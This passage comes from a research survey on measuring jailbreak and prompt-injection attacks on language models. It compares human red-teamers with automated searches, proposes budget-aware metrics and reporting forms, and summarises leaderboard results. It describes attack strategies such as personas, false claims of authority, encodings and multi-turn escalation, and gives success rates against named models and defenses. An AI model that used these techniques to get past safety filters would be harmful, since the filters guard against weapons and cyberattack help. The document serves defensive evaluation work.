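Nasr and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025, this time for prompt injection. They ran an online contest in which more than 500 participants wrote injections for scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated office environment described earlier. The contest offered seven ranked prizes totaling $14,600, plus $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge.

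In 29 cases, the contest used the same combination of scenario, model and defense as the team's evolutionary search.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The two other people who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The first row supports the claim that human red-teaming finds weaknesses the search misses, but it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. If 100 weak attackers each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

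The search ran only once per scenario, although its results vary a lot between runs. A fairer test would compare a group of people with the same number of independent searches.

Comparing the search with individuals avoids this problem, but only three people tried every scenario. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios out of 29, and picking the best of three afterward favors the humans. But people didn't put equal effort into every scenario, so even the best participant might have done better with a fixed number of attempts on each. The evidence is consistent with the search being about as good as a strong individual.

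The organizers also hid the models' names from the human participants and didn't tell them that a defense might be present, while the automated search received much more detailed feedback. The contest therefore doesn't test informed human attackers, who might have done considerably better. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give their red-teamers full details of any defense. They also advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defenses by hand, since the designer is often best placed to see the weak points.

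### Higher success rates with a defense than without

For five defenses, the organizers ran each challenge with and without the defense and calculated the share of all submissions that succeeded. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Defense | Model | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
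| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Grok 4 | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

The rate was higher with the defense in 17 of the 30 pairs of model and defense, and lower in 10. Taken literally, this would mean that adding a defense usually helps the attacker.

The contest's scoring is a more likely explanation. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, so participants had a reason to keep shortening prompts that already worked. A participant who fails 49 times and then succeeds once has a success rate of 2%. If they then submit 50 shorter versions and 40 of them work, their rate rises to 41%, although the system is no easier to break.

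The rate also depends on who took part. Nasr and colleagues note that participants ranged from experts to beginners, and that some may have used scripts to submit many poor attempts. If one such person entered only the undefended challenge, its rate would fall and the defense would look harmful. Participants could also have applied what they learned from one version of a challenge to the other.

There is further reason for doubt with PromptGuard and Protect AI, because a filter can block a text but has no obvious way to make the model more likely to obey one that gets through. Spotlighting changes what the model reads, so it could in principle have that effect, but these figures can't establish that it does.

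The same caution applies to defenses that appear to help. MELON's drop from 11.1% to 0.4% may be real, but it comes from a single scenario and from people who chose how often to try. To measure a defense's effect, researchers could send the same human-written prompts to the system with and without the defense, or randomly assign participants to one version and count how many succeed within a fixed number of attempts. The first method would be a static attack, so it would not measure people's ability to adjust to the defense.

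### Rewards for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic used a stricter definition of success for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 design had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers compared their implementation of that design with three successors, in which a classifier judges the answer together with the prompt. This makes it easier to catch a harmful answer disguised to look harmless on its own.

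Red-teamers received eight target questions and looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Language models graded each answer against a list of key information drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions at that level. The last column counts universal jailbreaks, defined here as attacks that got answers to all eight.

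| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final 2026 system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. For the 2025 design, the red-teamers estimated that the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours each.

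These numbers are encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 on average. Assuming independent discoveries, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The evidence for an improvement over the two intermediate systems is even weaker.

The Claude models that the classifiers protected also differed. Before the last two rounds, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. The samples and criteria should help attackers, so they would tend to make the later systems look worse.

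Finding no universal jailbreak in a reward program doesn't show that none exists. Participants made 569,000 queries to the system with two classifiers in sequence without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A large number of human attempts can therefore give false reassurance, just as a fixed algorithm can, if the most capable attackers don't take part.

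Anthropic's results also can't be compared directly with the 2024 study, in which people jailbroke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests with half an hour per attempt. Red-teamers in that study could use a new approach for every request, while Anthropic's participants needed one strategy that worked on most of the questions and preserved much of the detail. The detail matters because getting past a filter can make the model less capable. Two attacks on the older type of classifier cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

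### What counts as an attempt

The largest human tests are public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models in the company's November 2026 Hazard Hunt, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%) succeeded. Among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranks, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests have included both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and its summary doesn't separate the two, so the 2.8% doesn't measure either one alone.

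Each user message in this contest counts as one attempt, so a jailbreak on the tenth message of a conversation is recorded as ten attempts and one success. This method can produce a low success rate even when every conversation ends in a jailbreak. The published conversations from Li and colleagues' study all did, but they average 5.4 prompts each, so their success rate per message would be about 18%.

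The 2.8% average also combines very different participants. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people (26%) broke any model, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. A company that wants to know what a skilled attacker could do would learn more from the best participants' results than from the average. The average doesn't measure the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, either.

An earlier contest had a similar success rate, but the similarity means little. In March and April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time (Gray Swan, 2025). Zou, Lin and colleagues describe those attempts as prompt injections in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The fall from 3.4% to 2.8% could reflect safer models, harder tasks, less skilled participants or a different way of counting.

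In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to red-team leading models. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacks on agents demand more technical skill because participants have to set up the environment and plant the attack in it. A lower success rate could therefore partly reflect a shortage of suitable attackers.

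Contests usually show quickly whether a model can be broken at all. In another Gray Swan contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents through prompt injection. NIST reports that they found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models.

### Evidence in favor of automation

Some of the best evidence for automation comes from Crucible, an online platform where people attack AI systems in set challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared users who worked by hand with those who used automation. Its unit of analysis is all of one user's attempts at one challenge.

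| Approach | Success rate |
|---|---|
| By hand | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 76.9% |
| Automation and work by hand | 63.1% |

Automation did better on most types of challenge, though only 3% to 5% of users tried it. The figures combine different types of challenge, so they don't give a separate result for jailbreaks or prompt injections.

Users chose their own methods, and those who could automate an attack were probably more skilled or more determined than the rest, which could account for some of the difference. People may have combined methods mainly on challenges where their first approach had failed, so the lower success rate for mixed approaches doesn't show that human involvement makes attacks less successful.

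The Crucible results also compare people who use automated tools with people who don't. A user who writes a program for a particular challenge has already studied the target and decided what to search for. That is quite different from running GCG or PAIR with default settings. The results are therefore good evidence that red-teamers should use automation, but only weak evidence that a fixed attacker could replace them.

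### What people and algorithms each find

People have done best where an attack requires working out how a defense behaves or steering a conversation over several turns. In the 2024 study, their success also varied less by subject than that of automated attacks, which had particular trouble with requests for harassment and bullying. People can also find faults outside the model, as Anthropic's researchers did when they discovered during development and human red-teaming that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. A fixed attacker that tests only the model and its classifier would miss a bug that appears only in the deployed system.

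Algorithms are better than people at covering many variations of a known idea and at repeating a test exactly. With access to gradients, they can also find token strings that no person would think to write. Nasr and colleagues' search tried various languages, encodings, document formats and disguises without specific human guidance, but on a quick review the team saw no strategy that was new to the literature. An attack often doesn't need to be new to succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness found in its tests of four leading models belonged to a known class of attack.

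Automated attackers may do better relative to human red-teamers as attacker models improve. Jain and colleagues' contests showed that success can depend heavily on which model plays the attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search might match or beat the best individual in the 2025 contest if a stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its injections.

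## Measuring and reporting the attacker's budget and knowledge

An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless readers know the attacker's budget. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, an attacker wants a libelous story about someone famous. The first model writes it at once, but the second gives in only on the tenth try. Both models have an ASR of 100% if the test allows ten attempts, but if it allows only one, the first model's ASR is still 100% and the second's is 0%.

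### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 2.8% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. On that benchmark, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The table applies the formula to all three rates.

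| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 30% | 76% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 51% | 94% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 77% | 99.7% |

Gemini 4 Neon's attack success rate is four times GPT-6.2 Astra's with one attempt but only 1.3 times with 100 attempts, so even a comparison between models depends on the attacker's budget.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. For a given average success rate, differences in difficulty between requests can only make the real result lower than the estimate, because extra attempts are wasted on requests that never break. An attacker who learns from failures can make it higher by doing better on later attempts, as in the prompt-injection contests described earlier.

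We can check the formula against published results. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) introduced a jailbreak defense that makes a model assess the whole conversation before each answer and weigh an innocent reading of the user's intent against a hostile one. The paper tested the defense with AutoDAN-Turbo, which develops its own jailbreak strategies, and reported how many of 120 requests succeeded within three, five and ten attempts. The predictions below use the value of $p$ calculated from the three-attempt result.

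| Target | Broken within 3 attempts | Predicted for 10 | Observed for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 98% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TRACE | 11.7% | 34% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 98% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with TRACE | 5.8% | 18% | 16.7% |

The formula is fairly accurate over this short range. Its largest error is for the undefended Llama model, where it predicts that about three requests would remain unbroken after ten attempts, but 11 did. It is less accurate when each attempt uses a different attack. In one condition of *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, with the Llama Guard filter protecting GPT-5.2, a fixed sequence of attacks had broken 19% of requests after three attempts and the same share after five. The formula would have predicted 30% after five. Researchers making claims about 100 attempts should therefore run 100, at least on a sample of requests.

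### What each unit of cost leaves out

Researchers count an attacker's budget in queries, computation, money or working time.

| Unit | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Attacks on hosted models, whose operators can count and limit queries | Work between queries, such as running a second model to write prompts |
| Computation | Comparing gradient searches with attacks that use only text | Human work, waiting time, and who pays for the hardware |
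| Dollars | Comparing the cost of an attack with its value to the attacker | Free or stolen access, and often the attacker's own labor |
| Human hours | Red-teaming, and the effort of designing an attack | Differences in skill and tools, and sometimes the time people spent on failures |

Attacks that take very different amounts of effort can have the same query count. For example, an attacker can run hundreds of steps of GCG on an open model and then send the finished suffix to a closed one in a single query. Dollar figures are easier to interpret, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four leading models it covers broke for less than $300 each. But a dollar figure can change even if the safeguards stay the same, for example if a developer halves its prices.

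Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the attacker's budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 250-token answer takes about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs. One step of the GCG attack in their study, which tries 128 candidate suffixes of a prompt about 100 tokens long, takes more than 180 TFLOPs. A test that limits every attack to ten steps therefore lets GCG use about 50 times as much of the target model's computation as an attack that sends one prompt per step.

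### Risk-compute curves

*Risk Under Pressure*, the June 2026 paper in which Ehghaghi and colleagues set out this method, covers jailbreaks of ten open models. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and randomly chosen templates, with up to ten steps for each of 200 HarmBench requests. The method needs two quantities. Empirical risk is the share of $n$ trials that succeed within $\lambda$ steps:

$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{\text{trials that succeed within }\lambda\text{ steps}}{n}.$$

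Average cumulative computation is what the attacker has spent per trial by then. If $C_i(\lambda)$ is the computation that trial $i$ uses within the limit of $\lambda$ steps, it is

$$\bar C(\lambda)=\frac{C_1(\lambda)+C_2(\lambda)+\dots+C_n(\lambda)}{n}.$$

A trial uses computation only until it succeeds, and a trial that never succeeds uses all $\lambda$ steps. Suppose an attacker tries four requests, using 10 units of computation per step. It succeeds on the first request at step 1, the second at step 2 and the third at step 4, but never succeeds on the fourth.

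| Step limit | Empirical risk | Average computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 |

Plotting the second column against the third gives the risk-compute curve. The computation needed to reach 50% risk is the average computation at the first limit where risk is at least 50%. Here, that is 17.5 units. The next table gives this measure in TFLOPs for four of the models, with the ASR after ten steps in parentheses.

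| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR to reach 50% risk and more than 17 times as much as the templates. Success rates alone don't show this difference. An attacker who could choose among the three would start with the templates, so a defense that stopped only GCG would do little to protect the model.

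The totals include the judge's computation. By the formula above, an answer from Qwen2.5-0.5B takes at most about 0.3 TFLOPs, yet the templates needed 8.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk. Most of that must have gone to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters. An attacker who reads the answers personally wouldn't need that computation. The paper also reports judge inputs of roughly 2,000 tokens, which would take about 32 TFLOPs per verdict, more than several of its published totals. The comparisons between attacks are therefore more useful than the absolute figures.

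Total computation also depends on the size of the target model. GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the smallest one, and much of that difference arises because each step takes about 15 times as much computation on a model 15 times the size. When the target is a hosted model, the operator does the computation needed to run it, and the attacker pays whatever the operator charges.

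The extra safety training in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL lowered PAIR's ASR from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of adversarial prompts in natural language, unlike the token strings GCG finds. This could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why GCG did better than before.

The short search makes the reversal harder to interpret. Ten steps are 2% of GCG's usual 500, so the experiment shows only that GCG made faster early progress against the safety-trained model. A full-length search might break both models on most requests, and "not reached" in the table means only that ten steps weren't enough.

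The curves for PAIR on the same two models cross. The original model was more robust at low budgets and the safety-trained one at higher budgets, so a test at a single budget could have favored either. Later training can also undo earlier gains, as it did in another family, Tulu 3. The templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers, 67% after training on human preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

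An average over requests can also hide targets that take little computation to attack. On Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk on harassment and bullying, the category that required the most, as on cybercrime, which required the least.

### Cost per successful jailbreak

Miah and colleagues combine spending and success in one figure. If $\bar b$ is the average amount an attacker spends per request, including requests that never break, the cost per successful jailbreak is

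$$\hat c=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}}.$$

In the example with four requests, a limit of four steps gives 27.5 / 0.75 = 36.7 units per success. A limit of three gives 45 and a limit of two gives 35. The figure depends on when the attacker gives up, so a paper should state the limit.

Dividing the cost of a successful attack with a defense by the cost without it shows how many times the defense multiplies that cost. Miah and colleagues calculated this ratio for TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B under seven attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation.

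| Attack | In TRACE's training data | Unit of effort | ASR without TRACE | ASR with TRACE | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Yes | Reformulations | 86.7% | 1.7% | 121.9 |
| ActorAttack | Yes | Attempts | 45.0% | 4.2% | 11.9 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Yes | Iterations | 98.3% | 21.7% | 11.5 |
| X-Teaming | Yes | Turns | 90.8% | 20.8% | 6.4 |
| Crescendo | Yes | Turns | 74.2% | 14.2% | 5.2 |
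| FITD | No | Attempts | 80.8% | 20.0% | 6.5 |
| AMA | No | Iterations | 48.3% | 19.2% | 3.1 |

The units cancel within a row, but a ratio in turns isn't directly comparable with one in attempts, and an average over the column would have no clear meaning. The ratio also becomes unstable when successes are rare. ICON's 1.7% is two successes in 120 requests. With similar spending, one success would have given a ratio of about 244, and three about 81.

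The three largest ratios come from attacks that Miah and colleagues used to generate training data, although the test requests were new. The ratios for the two attacks not used for training data, 6.5 and 3.1, are a better guide to what an attacker with another published method would face. None of the seven attacks was adapted to counter TRACE, so the table doesn't show what budget an attacker who has studied TRACE would need.

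### Work that the budget doesn't count

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, from October 2026, shows how much an attacker can gain from information about which attacks work. The attacker had 30 published jailbreak attacks and could try five of them on each request. The study compared four ways of choosing the order:

- The simplest ranks attacks by their past success rates on 50 requests from another benchmark.
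- Another gives those rates to a language model along with descriptions of the attacks, the target and the request, and asks it for a ranking.
- A statistical method called Thompson sampling starts from past rates and updates its estimates after each request. It draws a plausible success rate for each attack from the current estimates and ranks the attacks by the results, so that uncertain attacks sometimes get a turn.
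- The last method combines the language model's ranking with feedback from earlier requests.

The table gives results for GPT-5.2 after five attempts. The last two columns show the average number of tokens per request divided by the attack success rate, with and without the ranking model's tokens.

| Ordering method | ASR, no defense | ASR, Llama Guard | Attack tokens per success, Llama Guard | All tokens per success, Llama Guard |
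|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77.0% | 19.0% | 70,100 | 70,100 |
| Language-model ranking | 79.0% | 28.0% | 72,300 | 114,500 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 25.4% | 45,500 | 45,500 |
| Ranking with feedback | 79.8% | 34.6% | 31,000 | 65,200 |

Without a defense, the order of the attacks made little difference to the ASR after five attempts. With Llama Guard, the ASR ranged from 19.0% to 34.6% depending on the order, with the same attacks, target and number of attempts. The filter had changed which attacks worked, so the attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten and the one in seventh place rose to first. Researchers who test a defense by trying published attacks in order of reputation may therefore use their limited attempts on the attacks that the filter handles best.

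If all tokens count equally, Thompson sampling used the fewest per success, though it wasn't the most successful method. Almost 90% of the ranking model's input was cached, and providers usually charge less for cached input, so the dollar cost of the two ranking methods would be lower than the last column suggests.

A limit of five attempts also leaves out what the attacker learned beforehand. When the attacks were tried in random order, without using past success rates, the ASR against undefended GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19%. Measuring the past rates of 30 attacks on 50 requests takes at least 1,500 runs, none of which count toward the five. The methods that use feedback also carry over information from earlier requests. By the hundredth request, the most successful method had made more than 350 attempts against Llama Guard. A report should list this preparation separately from the per-request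 budget.

### What the attacker knows

Besides access to the model, six kinds of information can help an attacker get past a defense.

| Information | What the attacker can do with it | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The defense's design | Aim at the rule the defense relies on | From a paper, released code or a leak |
| Its training data | Avoid the kinds of attack it has learned to recognize | From a public dataset, or by guessing which benchmarks the developers used |
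| Secrets, such as hidden keys | Pass a check that depends on them | From an insider, or by getting the system to reveal them |
| Detector scores | Tell which of two blocked prompts came closer to passing | By running the same detector, if it is public |
| Refusal messages | Work out which part of the system blocked a prompt | By using the system, unless all refusals look the same |
| A private copy | Practice without limits and send only the finished attack | By downloading the model or training a similar one |

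The value of each kind of knowledge depends on the defense. Against MELON, a defense against prompt injection, access to the design raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%. Detector scores matter most early in a search, when every prompt fails and the attacker would otherwise have no way to choose between them.

An inexact practice copy can still help an attacker, though a poor one has limited value. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and sent them to Qwen3-8B, a model 16 times the size, where they worked on 15% of requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then leveled off, so more optimization on the small model wouldn't have helped much.

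Some defense papers make a well-informed attacker more likely by publishing everything such an attacker needs. Miah and colleagues released TRACE's model, code and data, which is good scientific practice. Their paper also lists the 11 signs of manipulation the model looks for, such as claims of authority or gradual escalation. They acknowledge that an attacker could write prompts that avoid these signs, or try to manipulate the assessment the model writes before it answers. They didn't test either approach, so TRACE's results apply to attackers who know less about the defense than a reader of the paper does.

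### Ample resources or a realistic price

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead want tests to estimate what an attack would cost a realistic attacker. They start from the work factor, the effort required to break a system. Attackers have limited budgets and want a return, so a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the result is worth. On this view, a defense that makes attacks expensive can be as useful as one that makes them fail.

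Realistic prices are most useful when an operator has to choose between imperfect defenses. If an attacker with unlimited resources eventually breaks all of them, a test with ample resources gives them nearly the same score, and the operator doesn't learn that one costs $5 to break and another $5,000.

A measured price has the same weakness as a measured success rate, however. A defense's work factor is the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

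$$W=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{cost}(a).$$

Any attack that researchers try gives only an upper bound on $W$, because a cheaper attack may exist. Claiming that a system costs *at least* $5,000 to break therefore requires as thorough a search for attacks as claiming that attacks on it rarely succeed. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to any defense, and they acknowledge that doing so would probably give tighter estimates of robustness.

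Realistic budgets also vary with the goal. Someone who wants an insulting article will give up sooner than a group that wants help with a chemical weapon. Attacks today often need little compute. The GCG runs in *Risk Under Pressure* used the most compute of the three attacks, yet they took at most ten hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. Needing ten times as much wouldn't deter a serious attacker.

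Researchers can avoid most of this dispute by publishing success rates over a range of budgets that extends well past what they consider realistic. Operators can then use the result for the budget they expect attackers to have, and readers concerned about the worst case can use the result for the largest budget. Researchers still have to decide how much the attacker knows. Under Kerckhoffs' rule, they should assume the attacker knows the full design.

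### How serious the successes are

An ASR counts a success that gives an attacker nothing new the same as one that enables a serious attack. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0, for findings that are merely informative, to 4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

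- capability gain, meaning how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, meaning how many different tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is assigned level 0.

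Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. A severity rating should therefore include its date. Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its rating, since a public technique gets the full score for discoverability.

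The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, has made a similar proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the proposal would rate jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws.

Agreement on a scale wouldn't settle who does the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Gleave et al.) says that AI developers listen to outside researchers' reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update safeguards. Defense papers can leave less room for such disputes by giving the score on each axis and the reasons for it, so that others can check it.

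### A reporting form

The form below is for the invented defense from the first section, a filter whose designers reported an average ASR of 2% over three published attacks. They have since added a defense-aware version of the strongest attack, which uses a second model to rewrite prompts. All the entries are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Jailbreak: a usable answer to each of 100 harmful requests |
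| Access | Text only, through the same interface as ordinary users |
| Knowledge | The filter's full design and training data, but not its weights or blocking threshold |
| Feedback | The model's answer or a standard refusal; no filter scores |
| Tuning effort | 25 hours by one researcher, using 20 requests that are not in the test |
| Budget curve | 1 to 900 queries per request (next table); still rising at the end |
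| Restarts | Up to ten separate searches of 90 queries for each request |
| Judge | A language model; two people confirmed every success and found no jailbreaks among 300 randomly chosen failures |
| Cost to ordinary users | The system refuses 7% of harmless requests, up from 5%, and takes 0.4 seconds longer to answer |
| Severity of successes | Most answers repeat public information. The worst helps novices with several hacking tasks but gives experts nothing new; it takes little skill to use, and the technique is not public. Rated December 2026 |

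| Queries per request | No defense, published attack | New defense, published attack | New defense, defense-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0% | 1% |
| 10 | 45% | 1% | 6% |
| 90 | 71% | 4% | 19% |
| 900 | 83% | 7% | 38% |

At two cents per query, the defense-aware attack cost an average of $12.80 per request and succeeded on 38% of requests, so each success cost about $34. A success against the undefended model cost about $5, so the defended system was about seven times as expensive to break. These figures exclude the 25 hours of tuning. At $100 an hour, tuning would add $66 to the cost of each of the 38 successes, but only $2.50 per success if the attacker used the method successfully 1,000 times.

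## Fixed attackers as a minimum test and a way to rank models

A low attack success rate (ASR) from a fixed attacker proves little, but a high one shows that the safeguards have a gap, even if the attack was just a jailbreak copied from a forum. Fixed attacks also take little labor, so a developer can run them on every new version. Since the attack stays the same, a change in the result must come from the system, the judge or chance. With human red-teamers, a change could also come from the attackers, who learn as they go and try harder on some systems than on others.

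A fixed attacker is especially useful for comparing different companies' models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that comparing a model with its developer's previous one shows whether it has improved, but not how it compares with competitors' models.

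### How FAR.AI built a common test

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to test leading models' resistance to jailbreaks under the same conditions. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the method. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums:

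- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document;
- 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority;
- 17 transformations, which encode the text or turn it into an image;
- 6 fixed follow-up messages, sent after the model's first answer.

An attack combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The red-teamer chose techniques that usually work and did not tailor them to any particular model, so both sets are static.

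The requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests. Half are for technical information that has little legitimate use, and half openly state a harmful aim. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

Running 1,500 combinations on 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million attempts, so the test eliminates weak combinations early. It first tries each combination on eight requests per domain, and the combination must succeed on at least four to continue. The next stage uses 24 new requests per domain and requires at least 12 successes. Only combinations that pass both stages are tried on all 72 requests per domain. A combination that succeeds on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so that stage should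 eliminate few universal jailbreaks.

### Results from July 2026

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, 2026, and the other three models in the table in the week of July 13.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
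| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A minimum test needs to include attacks. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied at least once on 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. A test of plain requests would have found little difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

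The expert's combinations were universal 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Random search wasted many attempts on techniques that didn't help or lowered the success rate. The choice of techniques also changed the apparent gap between the two models. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random set but only 1.7 times as many in the expert set.

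In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with medium reasoning, while Grok and Gemini ran with high reasoning. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference doesn't explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best.

The judge is a bigger source of uncertainty. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an answer had to pass on all three. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. This makes the test much stricter than a 75% threshold sounds. If the judge's misses were independent, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 55 on average, barely above the threshold of 54.

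Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreaks on any of the four models. Filters are probably the main reason, since Gemini blocked at least 97% of plain biology requests before the model wrote an answer, and Grok blocked at least 80%. The result is still weaker evidence than it appears, because the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. Even a perfect jailbreak would therefore score only about 48.

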